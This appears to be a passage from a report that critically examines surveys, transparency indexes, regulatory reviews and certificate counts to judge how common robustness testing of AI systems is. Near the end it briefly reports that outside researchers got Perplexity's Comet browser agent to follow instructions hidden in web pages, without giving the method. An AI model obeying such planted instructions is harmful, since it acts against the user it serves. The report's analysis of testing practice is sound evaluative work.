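Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. The team says little about how it found the organisations, but it chose ones with fairly mature machine learning and included no start-ups.

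In the paper's results, 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. This count excludes three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, possibly because it adds those three to the 22. The shares are almost the same (88% and 89%), but 22 of 25 is the safer figure to quote.

The wording also varies between the text of the results, which is about having the right tools, and the table next to it, which gives the question as "Do you secure your ML systems today" (three answered yes and 22 no). The 88% is therefore not the share of organisations that did no testing, since a firm could run a few attacks with free software and still feel that it lacked the right tools.

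Other answers suggest most of the organisations had barely started. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried more about phishing and malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed popular toolkits for building models already resisted attacks, and one respondent who rented models expected the supplier to make them robust.

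Most of these organisations had more reason than usual to worry about attackers, so the average user of machine learning in 2020 was probably no better prepared. But the interviews are six years old and came before today's language-model agents. Kumar and colleagues also excluded distribution shift and other natural disturbances, so even thorough testing for fog and sensor faults would not have counted.

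### What 139 practitioners had seen

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues used the ranking of attacks from the Microsoft interviews to design a larger survey. Their anonymous questionnaire had 32 questions, and 139 people completed it. They recruited from their own contacts first, then sent direct messages to members of online groups for machine-learning practitioners, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or that the topic was irrelevant to them. The survey therefore probably overstates how much practitioners in general know about security.

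Twenty-four participants (17%) said that somebody had circumvented their organisation's AI. Grosse and colleagues then asked them to describe what had happened:

| What the participant described | Number |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach, possibly unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

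Two of the five cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. So at most 3.6% of participants who gave clear answers reported a recognisable attack on machine learning, about a fifth of what the first question alone would suggest.

About half of the participants thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely. Fourteen said that poisoning did not matter to them because no outsider could reach their training data, and an organisation in that position may sensibly spend its testing budget on something else. But five people who dismissed attacks through altered inputs talked about their training data instead, so they had probably misunderstood the question.

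The questionnaire also covered defences, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response plans. Grosse and colleagues counted how many of these measures each organisation had, from none to seven. The number varied with whether somebody had circumvented the organisation's AI, how likely the participant thought an attack was, and how far the organisation had progressed in using machine learning. Its size made no significant difference.

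Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether attacks lead organisations to adopt more measures or whether organisations with more measures are better at noticing attacks. The number of measures is also a weak guide to testing. Documentation counts as much as any other measure, so an organisation could have several measures without ever having tested a model.

### Official surveys of AI use

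Regulators have no testing services to sell, so their surveys would be a useful check on the industry's own, but their best-known figures measure the use of AI rather than testing. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) followed surveys in 2019 and 2022, and added questions on generative AI. It covered firms regulated by the Bank or by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 118 firms that took part, 75% already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Nearly half of the firms using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it. These firms can still run tests on a model, but they may find it hard to choose which conditions to test.

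The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another survey, from early 2025, in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 16% across the whole economy. Adoption was 75% in the other survey, although the two cover industries that largely overlap. Firm size probably explains part of the gap, since the government found that larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. The surveys may also have defined AI differently.

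A survey on testing would have the same difficulty. Suppose 16% of firms use AI, and half of those test it for robustness. A survey of all firms would show that 8% test, while a survey of firms that use AI would show 50%. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who compared them without checking who was surveyed would wrongly conclude that the surveys disagreed.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF, 2026), covers AI adoption, impact and risks worldwide. A newer survey by the Bank of England and the FCA was open to firms until 31 July 2026, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026). Anyone looking for an official benchmark would need to check both for questions about robustness or adversarial testing, because adoption figures do not show whether firms do this testing.

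### HackerOne's 89%

HackerOne, which sells security testing, surveyed organisations about testing, and its survey is probably the source of a claim in *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (Williams, 2026) that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing for their AI systems. But in the headline of its press release, HackerOne (2026) reports that 89% of organisations that lack testing see more frequent attacks related to AI. Williams also reports later in the article that 89% of the organisations in HackerOne's "gap" had an attack or vulnerability in the past year. The claim about comprehensive testing may therefore be a misreading.

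The survey ran in January and February 2026, according to Stephens in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t*. The 303 participants were security leaders at organisations with revenue above $250 million in six countries. They oversaw security testing for their organisations' AI, according to HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface*. An organisation that does no such testing is unlikely to have anyone in that job, so the survey would tend to miss those that had done least.

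Of these leaders, 66% said they formally tested at least 61% of their AI systems. The other 34% tested less, which fits HackerOne's statement that more than a third fall into the gap. These figures are hard to reconcile with 89% lacking comprehensive testing unless "comprehensive" means something much stricter, such as testing nearly every system.

HackerOne also describes a 28-percentage-point gap, which it gets by subtracting the 66% from the 94% of organisations that run more AI systems than a year ago. The two figures measure different things. A firm that grew from four systems to five and tested all five counts towards both figures, although it has no gap.

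The reported link with attacks is weaker than the headline suggests. Across all participants, 84% reported an attack or vulnerability. If 34% of organisations are in the gap and 89% of those reported one, the figure for the other organisations must be about 81%. With roughly 100 organisations in one group and 200 in the other, a difference of eight points is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Counting attacks and vulnerabilities together is also a problem, because thorough testing finds vulnerabilities and could make a careful organisation look worse.

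The 66% figure is more useful, though it comes from a company with an interest in the subject and covers only security testing. A firm could count a system as formally tested after checking whether it leaks passwords, without testing it on noisy or unfamiliar data.

### What has become routine in responsible AI

A much larger body of research covers responsible AI, a broad term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and 28 included surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, a form of workplace observation, and two used controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company is a large AI developer.

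The review describes a clear change. Before about 2023, responsible AI work usually depended on a few enthusiasts, and companies often looked for unfair results only after a public complaint. More recent studies report specialised jobs, internal policies and established procedures. Deng and colleagues follow three tasks in detail:

- **Fairness testing:** some companies now have a regular process for checking whether a system treats groups of people differently, and some teams consider this when they first define the problem.
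- **Explainability:** teams increasingly set requirements for how well people should be able to understand a model's output.
- **Documentation:** specialised staff record how models behave, and at some companies the quality of these records counts towards an employee's performance targets.

Robustness testing is not among the three. This is only weak evidence that it is rare, because Deng and colleagues chose the tasks researchers had studied most often. The review includes some related work, such as companies that involve users in red teaming, and two studies of practitioners who adapt general frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to their own organisations. It does not report what share of companies do either.

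Fairness testing is still an encouraging precedent. As in robustness testing, somebody has to choose conditions, run a model and compare the results with a standard. The practice seems to have gone from improvised to routine at some companies within about five years. Public controversies over biased systems helped, as did free software made for the purpose.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training for the work, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than building and releasing AI. Free software doesn't make up for the lack of knowledge or training. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to justify the model. A team could misuse a robustness toolkit in the same way, by trying twenty kinds of image noise and reporting only the ones the model handled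 well.

Some of the studies covered finance, human resources and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination already apply. Organisations in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided enough support or people with the right expertise. A manager there could truthfully say in a survey that their organisation requires fairness testing, even if nobody does it well.

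### Forty-three requirements for auditing robustness

In the most recent study, from October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues wanted to establish what a framework for auditing robustness should contain. They searched for research published since 2019, screened 2,890 records and kept 74 papers. They then collected passages relevant to auditing, grouped those that expressed the same need, and wrote a requirement for each group. For example, passages about robust models losing accuracy or fairness became a requirement to state what trade-offs the auditor assumes. They ended up with 43 requirements in 16 categories.

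The searches included only papers that mentioned interviews or surveys as well as practitioners, developers or similar people. This reduced the number of irrelevant papers, but Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that it may have excluded technical research that matters for an audit.

They then invited 1,720 people to rate the requirements, about 1,200 found through software projects on GitHub and 520 through LinkedIn. Between 8 July and 15 August 2026 they received 143 responses, and they discarded 15 that looked random, inconsistent or meaningless. The remaining 128 people each rated all 43 requirements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% expressed agreement, 12.9% were neutral and 5.9% expressed disagreement.

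The table gives the results for five requirements that correspond to the main subjects of the official advice.

| Requirement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: define who is responsible, and how to escalate and repair problems | 107 (84%) | 13 | 8 |
| Independent review | 97 (76%) | 26 | 5 |
| Coverage: test data that covers the relevant groups, conditions and unusual cases | 110 (86%) | 12 | 6 |
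| Stress tests of the model | 104 (81%) | 16 | 8 |
| Reporting: document risks, evidence and conclusions | 111 (87%) | 9 | 8 |

Independent review had the least support of the five requirements. Owotogbe and colleagues called a requirement "strongly supported" if at least 75% of people agreed with it and the median rating was at least "agree". Independent review narrowly qualified, with 97 people agreeing when 96 were needed. Few people objected, but one in five was neutral. The ratings alone don't show why, but some may have thought that a low-risk system does not need an outside reviewer, and others may have had no experience of independent review.

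Support was highest (88%) for making sure that tools for robustness checks work with the organisation's other software, a modest, practical demand that hardly anybody would oppose. It was lowest (72%) for choosing whom to involve by how exposed they are to the risk.

Participants also wrote 586 usable or partly usable comments, two-thirds of which led to changes in wording or scope. One person warned against overburdening low-risk systems. Another worried that human oversight would turn into "rubber-stamping". Several pointed out that a system can have a defence and still not be robust, so an auditor should check whether the defence works.

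Two comments led to a 44th requirement, on suppliers. An auditor should identify the outside models, data, software and services that a system depends on, assess what would happen if they failed or changed, and state how limits on access to them restrict the conclusion. The refund agent runs on a bought-in model, so the requirement would apply to it. Nobody has rated this requirement because the team added it after the survey.

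### Why agreement is not uptake

The 81% rate of agreement with these requirements reflects what participants thought an audit should include, not how many organisations audit for robustness. Agreeing that a step belongs in an audit did not commit them to doing it. A shop's product manager, for example, might strongly agree that independent review is important but skip it because Christmas is two weeks away.

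In the same survey, 81% of participants agreed that organisations should continuously monitor the robustness of AI systems in use, but only 29 of the 128 (23%) had taken part in such monitoring. The same share, 81%, supported stress tests, and 57% had done robustness testing themselves. Part of the gap in monitoring is to be expected, since a participant's colleagues may do it. The 57% is probably higher than among AI practitioners in general, because the team looked for participants by searching for terms such as "AI robustness".

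The sample has other limits:

- **Response rate.** Only 8.3% of those invited responded, and people who care about robustness were probably more likely to do so. If everybody else would have agreed with just half of the requirements, agreement among all 1,720 would be about 53%.
- **Age.** Seventy-three participants (57%) were between 18 and 24. Many were probably students or in their first jobs, with little say over whether a product is released.
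- **Experience.** About 40% had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years.
- **Location.** About half lived in Asia and 17% in Europe, so the results may be a poor guide to opinion among firms preparing for the EU AI Act.

Deloitte, which sells auditing and consulting services, provided some of the funding. The researchers say it had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

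The form of the questions may also have raised agreement. All 43 requirements sounded desirable, and participants did not have to choose between them. After rating thirty sensible proposals, a participant may well tick "agree" for the next thirteen without much thought. Organisations would have learned more about priorities if the team had asked participants to pick the five requirements they would pay for first.

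The catalogue is still useful as a checklist because its requirements come from a documented search and the comments improved them. Owotogbe and colleagues accept that nobody has yet tested whether using the requirements improves real audits. They propose having several auditors examine the same system with and without the list.

### How the wording changes the result

These studies asked such different questions that their percentages cannot form a trend.

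| Study | Question, in short | Result | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Do you secure your machine-learning systems today? | 3 of 25 said yes | What counts as securing a system |
| Grosse and colleagues | Has anybody circumvented your AI? | 24 of 139 said yes | Whether it was an attack on the model |
| HackerOne | How many of your AI systems do you formally test? | 66% said at least 61% of them | What the tests involve |
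| Owotogbe and colleagues | Should an audit include independent review? | 97 of 128 agreed | Whether their own organisations do it |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Have you done robustness testing? | 73 of 128 said yes | How often, and whether it affected a release |

The words "some", "most" and "comprehensive" can make a large difference even when the facts stay the same. Imagine 100 firms with ten AI systems each:

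| Systems tested | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One to six | 24 |
| Seven to nine | 55 |
| All ten | 11 |

The share of firms that report testing their AI systems depends on how testing is defined. When asked, 90% of firms say they do some testing, and 66% say they test most of their systems, meaning at least 61% of them. If "comprehensive" means testing all ten, 89% of firms lack comprehensive testing.

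These numbers are invented. They were chosen to match HackerOne's 66% and 89% and show that one set of firms could produce both figures, but they are not evidence that HackerOne's participants answered this way.

Counting the systems a firm tests also ignores how thorough each test is. Suppose only three of the 11 firms that test everything cover both natural disturbances and deliberate attacks. If a survey required both, 97% of the firms would fall short. Readers therefore need to know the exact survey question before they can tell from a percentage how common robustness testing is.

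### Who answers, and what they can know

People who report on their own organisations have reasons to make them look good, especially if they are responsible for the work they describe. Anonymity weakens these reasons but does not remove them. Admissions of weakness are usually more believable, so the 22 organisations that told Microsoft they lacked the right tools probably did lack them, though some may have exaggerated in the hope that Microsoft would offer help.

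Participants may also give an opinion on something they do not understand. Grosse and colleagues checked for this by including an invented attack, in which altered training data would delete a model after training. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that most had read the descriptions with some care. Some, however, still reported high concern about it.

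Survey respondents sometimes cannot know the facts. Williams reports that only 55% of the security leaders in HackerOne's survey said they fully tracked "shadow" AI, the tools that staff use without approval. The others cannot be sure what share of their organisation's systems they test. If a leader knows of ten systems and tests seven, the reported coverage is 70%. If staff also use five unregistered, untested systems, the real coverage is 47%, which puts the firm on the other side of the 61% line.

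A truthful answer can also leave out that the work was poor. For example, an organisation could report that it had held a red-team exercise even if a boss had hinted that the defenders should win, as described in the Chinese interviews.

It would be better to ask about particular events. A researcher could ask each firm which version of its most recently released AI system it tested, which changed conditions the tests covered, who set the acceptance criterion and when, and what happened after the last failure. A firm that keeps a record like the shop's could answer in a few minutes. The researcher could also put these questions separately to a developer and a manager, as Kumar and colleagues were well placed to do, and compare the answers. If the manager says that an independent reviewer approved the release and the developer cannot name one, the researcher should ask to see the record.

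## What published records and inspections show

Organisations' own publications, inspectors' reports and official registers contain evidence of testing. This evidence depends less than surveys do on what employees remember or choose to disclose. But none of it gives the share of organisations that test AI systems for robustness. Most of the available counts cover safety testing or evaluation in general. The closest is a count of medical devices whose makers publicly report testing at more than one site.

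Readers of public records may conclude that a firm never tested a system when it did but published nothing. They may also give a firm too much credit for a published test that was too easy to show much.

Suppose 30 out of 100 firms publish a robustness test, and only 10 of those tests cover difficult conditions. The other 70 firms might all have tested thoroughly in private, or not at all. Even if the 20 firms with weak published tests did nothing better in private, the share of firms that test well could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. An inspector could narrow that range by visiting a random 20 of the 70 firms that published nothing. If five of the 20 had tested well, the best estimate for all 100 firms would be about 28%.

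### Model cards on Hugging Face

A model card is a short public document that describes an AI model, its uses and its limits. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied the cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models. On 1 October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card, although the paper gives the share as 44.2%. The team used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained.

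| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

The extent of documentation also depends on whether one counts models or downloads. Only 6.6% of all models on the site had a card with an evaluation section. But models with any card accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most undocumented models had few users.

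Evaluation sections also contain less than their title suggests. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found performance results in only 26.9% of them. These results tended to be averages over a whole test set. Robustness was not one of the topics they counted, so the 15.4% figure can't be used to estimate how many developers tested for it.

In the same study, one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, so models can lack documentation even when writing it would take little effort. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with a control group, so developers may benefit from writing cards themselves.

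These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In a newer sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90%. That result can't be compared directly with the 15% found three years earlier, because the two studies used different samples and definitions. The newer study sorted documentation into 11 categories, including limitations and safety evaluation but not robustness, so a test on noisy images would have been counted under another heading.

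### What the largest developers disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms base their products. They used 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models, and the team gathered public information about the other six. This December edition is the latest shown on the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

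The table shows how many of the 13 companies disclosed each kind of evidence about testing.

| Evidence | Companies |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 2 |
| Results of risk evaluations carried out before release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 1 |
| Evaluations of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 0 |
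| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |

Wan and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason to publish good capability results, whereas disclosing risks could expose them to lawsuits. This would explain the difference between 12 and four companies even if there were no difference in how much they test. It also gives reason to expect that unfavourable robustness results stay private.

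The index has no separate indicator for robustness. In the 2025 edition the team merged its earlier groups on limitations and trustworthiness into one group on risks, so a company could presumably earn the points for risk evaluation without a robustness test. Two other indicators cover defences against adversarial attacks, but a company can satisfy them by describing its defences. The group containing these two averaged 75%, the highest of any group, while the group on risks averaged 32%. Companies are evidently more willing to describe their defences than to publish evidence that they work.

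The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. However, the team had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made several of the others stricter and scored some companies for the first time, so the fall is poor evidence that companies became more secretive. It is also no evidence that they tested less.

The scoring process also gives some idea of how much outsiders miss. After the companies responded to their first scores, the average rose by 9.7 points. For the six companies without reports of their own, the team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of public source, and it found information that the human searchers had overlooked on 8 to 17 indicators per company. If experts can miss information that a company has published, a blank entry is even weaker evidence about tests it kept private.

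### What developers disclose about agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used AI agent products as of 31 December 2025. It has 45 entries for each product, eight of them about safety. No public information was found for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). The gaps were most common for agents that automate office work (66%) and least common for chat products (44%).

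Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 AI agents they reviewed, and no information on outside testing for 23. Only three agents had documented outside tests. Four had their own system card, a longer document in which a developer describes a system and the tests it ran. The researchers did not count robustness separately, and they ran no tests themselves.

They gave credit only for evidence about the agent itself. A firm that built its product on a thoroughly tested model from OpenAI would still have a blank entry if it published nothing about the finished agent. The rule is strict but sensible, since tests of the model alone miss faults in what the firm adds to it.

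The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 made substantive comments. So for most agents, nobody with inside knowledge checked whether a blank meant that no test had taken place. Staufer and colleagues account for this by writing "none found" where their search found nothing and "none" only where they had confirmed there was nothing to find.

Their case studies include examples of both errors. HubSpot, which sells business software, discloses that an outside company it hired tried to break into its Breeze agents, which is known as a penetration test. HubSpot gives no method or results, so readers cannot tell whether the testers tried to manipulate the agents or only looked for ordinary software faults. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of robustness testing.

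Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, had no published safety evaluation. Perplexity had published research on defending against instructions hidden in web pages, so it may have tested Comet privately. The most specific public evidence about Comet's robustness came from outside security researchers, who in 2025 found several ways to make it follow such instructions.

### Whether outsiders could repeat the tests

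Some system cards report adversarial testing. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's evaluations of ChatGPT Agent covered jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompts. Wan and colleagues counted an evaluation as reproducible only if its code and prompts were published. IBM met that standard for its risk evaluations, while OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs published results but not enough detail to reproduce them.

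These findings concern models from the first half of 2025, which most of the companies have since replaced. No one appears to have published a count of how many system cards from 2026 report robustness tests, or of how many of those tests an outsider could repeat.

Developers reasonably object to publishing working attack prompts, which would help attackers, but they could publish the rest of the test record. Another evaluator could then run a comparable test with new prompts, although the results would not match exactly.

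The objection does not apply to natural disturbances. Knowing which spelling mistakes a developer used does not make anyone more dangerous, so the developer can publish the whole test. Publishing even the number of trials would help. A card reporting that a model handled 98% of misspelt requests correctly could mean 49 out of 50 or 4,900 out of 5,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 9% in the first case and under 2.5% in the second.

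### A supervisor's review of banks in Singapore

A supervisor can ask for records that the public never sees, so its reviews are a good way to correct the first error. In mid-2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, examined how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. It published its observations that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), which has separate sections on development, validation and monitoring.

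Robustness is an explicit subject of the review. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* lists several relevant kinds of test:

- sensitivity analysis, in which testers change an input slightly and see how much the output changes
- checks on separate groups within the population
- stress tests
- simulated attacks

The summary also mentions performance thresholds, checks before deployment and monitoring for changes in data.

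Digital Policy Alert calls these "testing requirements", which makes them sound more binding than they were. Clifford Chance's *Good Practices for AI Model Risk Management for Singapore Financial Institutions* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes them as good practices that MAS observed during the review. An observed good practice is evidence that at least one bank followed it, but doesn't show how many banks did or whether they applied it to every important model.

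The choice of banks also limits the evidence. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* calls them "key banks", and they probably have more specialists than a small lender or insurer. Although the review is good evidence that robustness testing is practical in a well-resourced bank, it only weakly supports the conclusion that such testing is common in finance.

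MAS later proposed guidelines that build on the review and include evaluation and testing in proportion to the risk. A future review could use the same access to count test results. For example, MAS could take a random sample of each bank's high-risk models and report, without naming any bank, how many were stress-tested in the past year, how many failed, and how many of those failures led to a change.

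### Testing rules for US federal agencies

American federal agencies have to test some of their AI systems. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which it describes as AI that could have significant impacts when deployed. The practices include testing before deployment, assessing the likely impact, monitoring for harm and training staff. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the affected systems.

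FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the requirements. Some had met them, including the Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others had reclassified some of their systems or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The named agencies are only examples, so they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. FedScoop relied largely on what agencies told it, so this evidence is closer to a survey than to an inspection.

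An agency can raise its compliance rate without running new tests by reclassifying systems. If it has tested 12 of its 20 high-impact systems, its rate is 60%. If it then decides that the other eight are not high-impact, its rate rises to 100%. That decision may be correct, since the agency could have been too cautious at first. But anyone comparing agencies would need the number of high-impact systems before and after reclassification, and the reasons for each change. Agencies' earlier compliance plans varied widely in how they approached high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, so their lists may not have been comparable even before any reclassification.

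Waivers raise a similar problem, because an agency that has waived a practice can comply without carrying it out. No government-wide total of waivers appears to be available, and there is no separate count of robustness tests. As far as the public reports show, an agency could test a chatbot only on ordinary, well-spelt questions and still say it had met the testing requirement.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, does not seem to have audited agencies' testing under the memorandum. The GAO review *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (March 2026) was about privacy.

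Another GAO report covers how agencies buy AI. Officials at five departments and agencies described their difficulties, which GAO grouped into six areas, including early testing and continuous evaluation. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* explains that AI systems vary widely and can be hard to assess. OMB's guidance advises agencies to test a product before awarding the contract and to use data the seller cannot see in independent evaluations.

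Agencies also had no system for learning from one another's attempts. Officials at four of them, including Defense and Veterans Affairs, told GAO that they were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require them to collect any. If one agency discovered that its contract gave it no right to test a product by attacking it before paying, another could easily sign the same terms. Their accounts are evidence of obstacles to testing, which the officials had no obvious reason to invent, but they don't show how many systems went untested.

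### Medical devices and the number of test sites

Medical device makers have to give regulators evidence before they can sell a product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it authorises, so researchers can count how many summaries include a given kind of evidence.

*How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed public documents for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them (72%), the documents reported no evaluation at more than one site. Testing at several sites matters for robustness because hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and procedures. To illustrate the risk, the researchers used X-rays from one site to train models to detect collapsed lungs, and the models performed substantially worse at other sites.

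Only 41 summaries gave the number of test sites, and four of those reported a single site. The other 89 gave no number, so the summaries do not show that 72% of the devices were tested at a single site. The share tested at several sites could be as low as 28%, if all 89 of those devices were tested at one site, or as high as 97%, if none were. The FDA may have seen details in the confidential applications that would settle the question.

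A reported test at several sites may still be weak. Eight of the 41 devices were tested at only two sites, which might have used the same scanner. Testing at several hospitals also covers only the variation between those hospitals. To find out how a device performs when a patient moves or a scanner is badly adjusted, its maker has to create those conditions deliberately. There appears to be no count of how many authorised devices publicly report such tests. The FDA has also authorised many more AI devices since 2020.

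### Counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives certificate counts for 16 management standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates issued by outside bodies, would be the natural source for that figure. ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, had 96,709 certificates.

Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* counts accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025. Readers can check whether it includes a total for ISO/IEC 42001. *LAAF* (August 2026), a paper on accountability for language model applications, still described the evidence on adoption of the standard as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

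The public registers make it hard to fill the gap in the evidence. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, searched 9,278 records from the UKAS register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, although the certification body BSI had announced nine months earlier that it held UKAS accreditation for the standard. The consultancy adds that the international database IAF CertSearch doesn't let users list certificates by the body that issued them. An empty search result may therefore reflect the limits of the register more than what firms have done.

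When totals appear, changes from year to year will need careful interpretation. Certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, rose by 76% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, from 837,978 to 1,474,118. Real growth on that scale is unlikely for a standard that is decades old. China accounted for 44% of the 2024 total, so a change in how fully one large country reports could explain most of such an increase.

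The certificates may also differ in quality. According to Tesseract Academy, ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. A count that combined certificates from before and after that date would not show any difference in quality between them.

The standard covers a firm's management and not individual AI systems, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) also points out, so even a perfect count of certificates would give little information about robustness. It wouldn't show how many AI systems each firm runs, how many of them it tested, or what happened when one failed. It would also leave out firms that follow the standard without paying for a certificate.

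Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. The standards they looked for included ISO/IEC 42001, but also several that concern ordinary information security. Internal safety results were unpublished for 25 of the 30 agents, so at least 20 had a documented standard but no published results.
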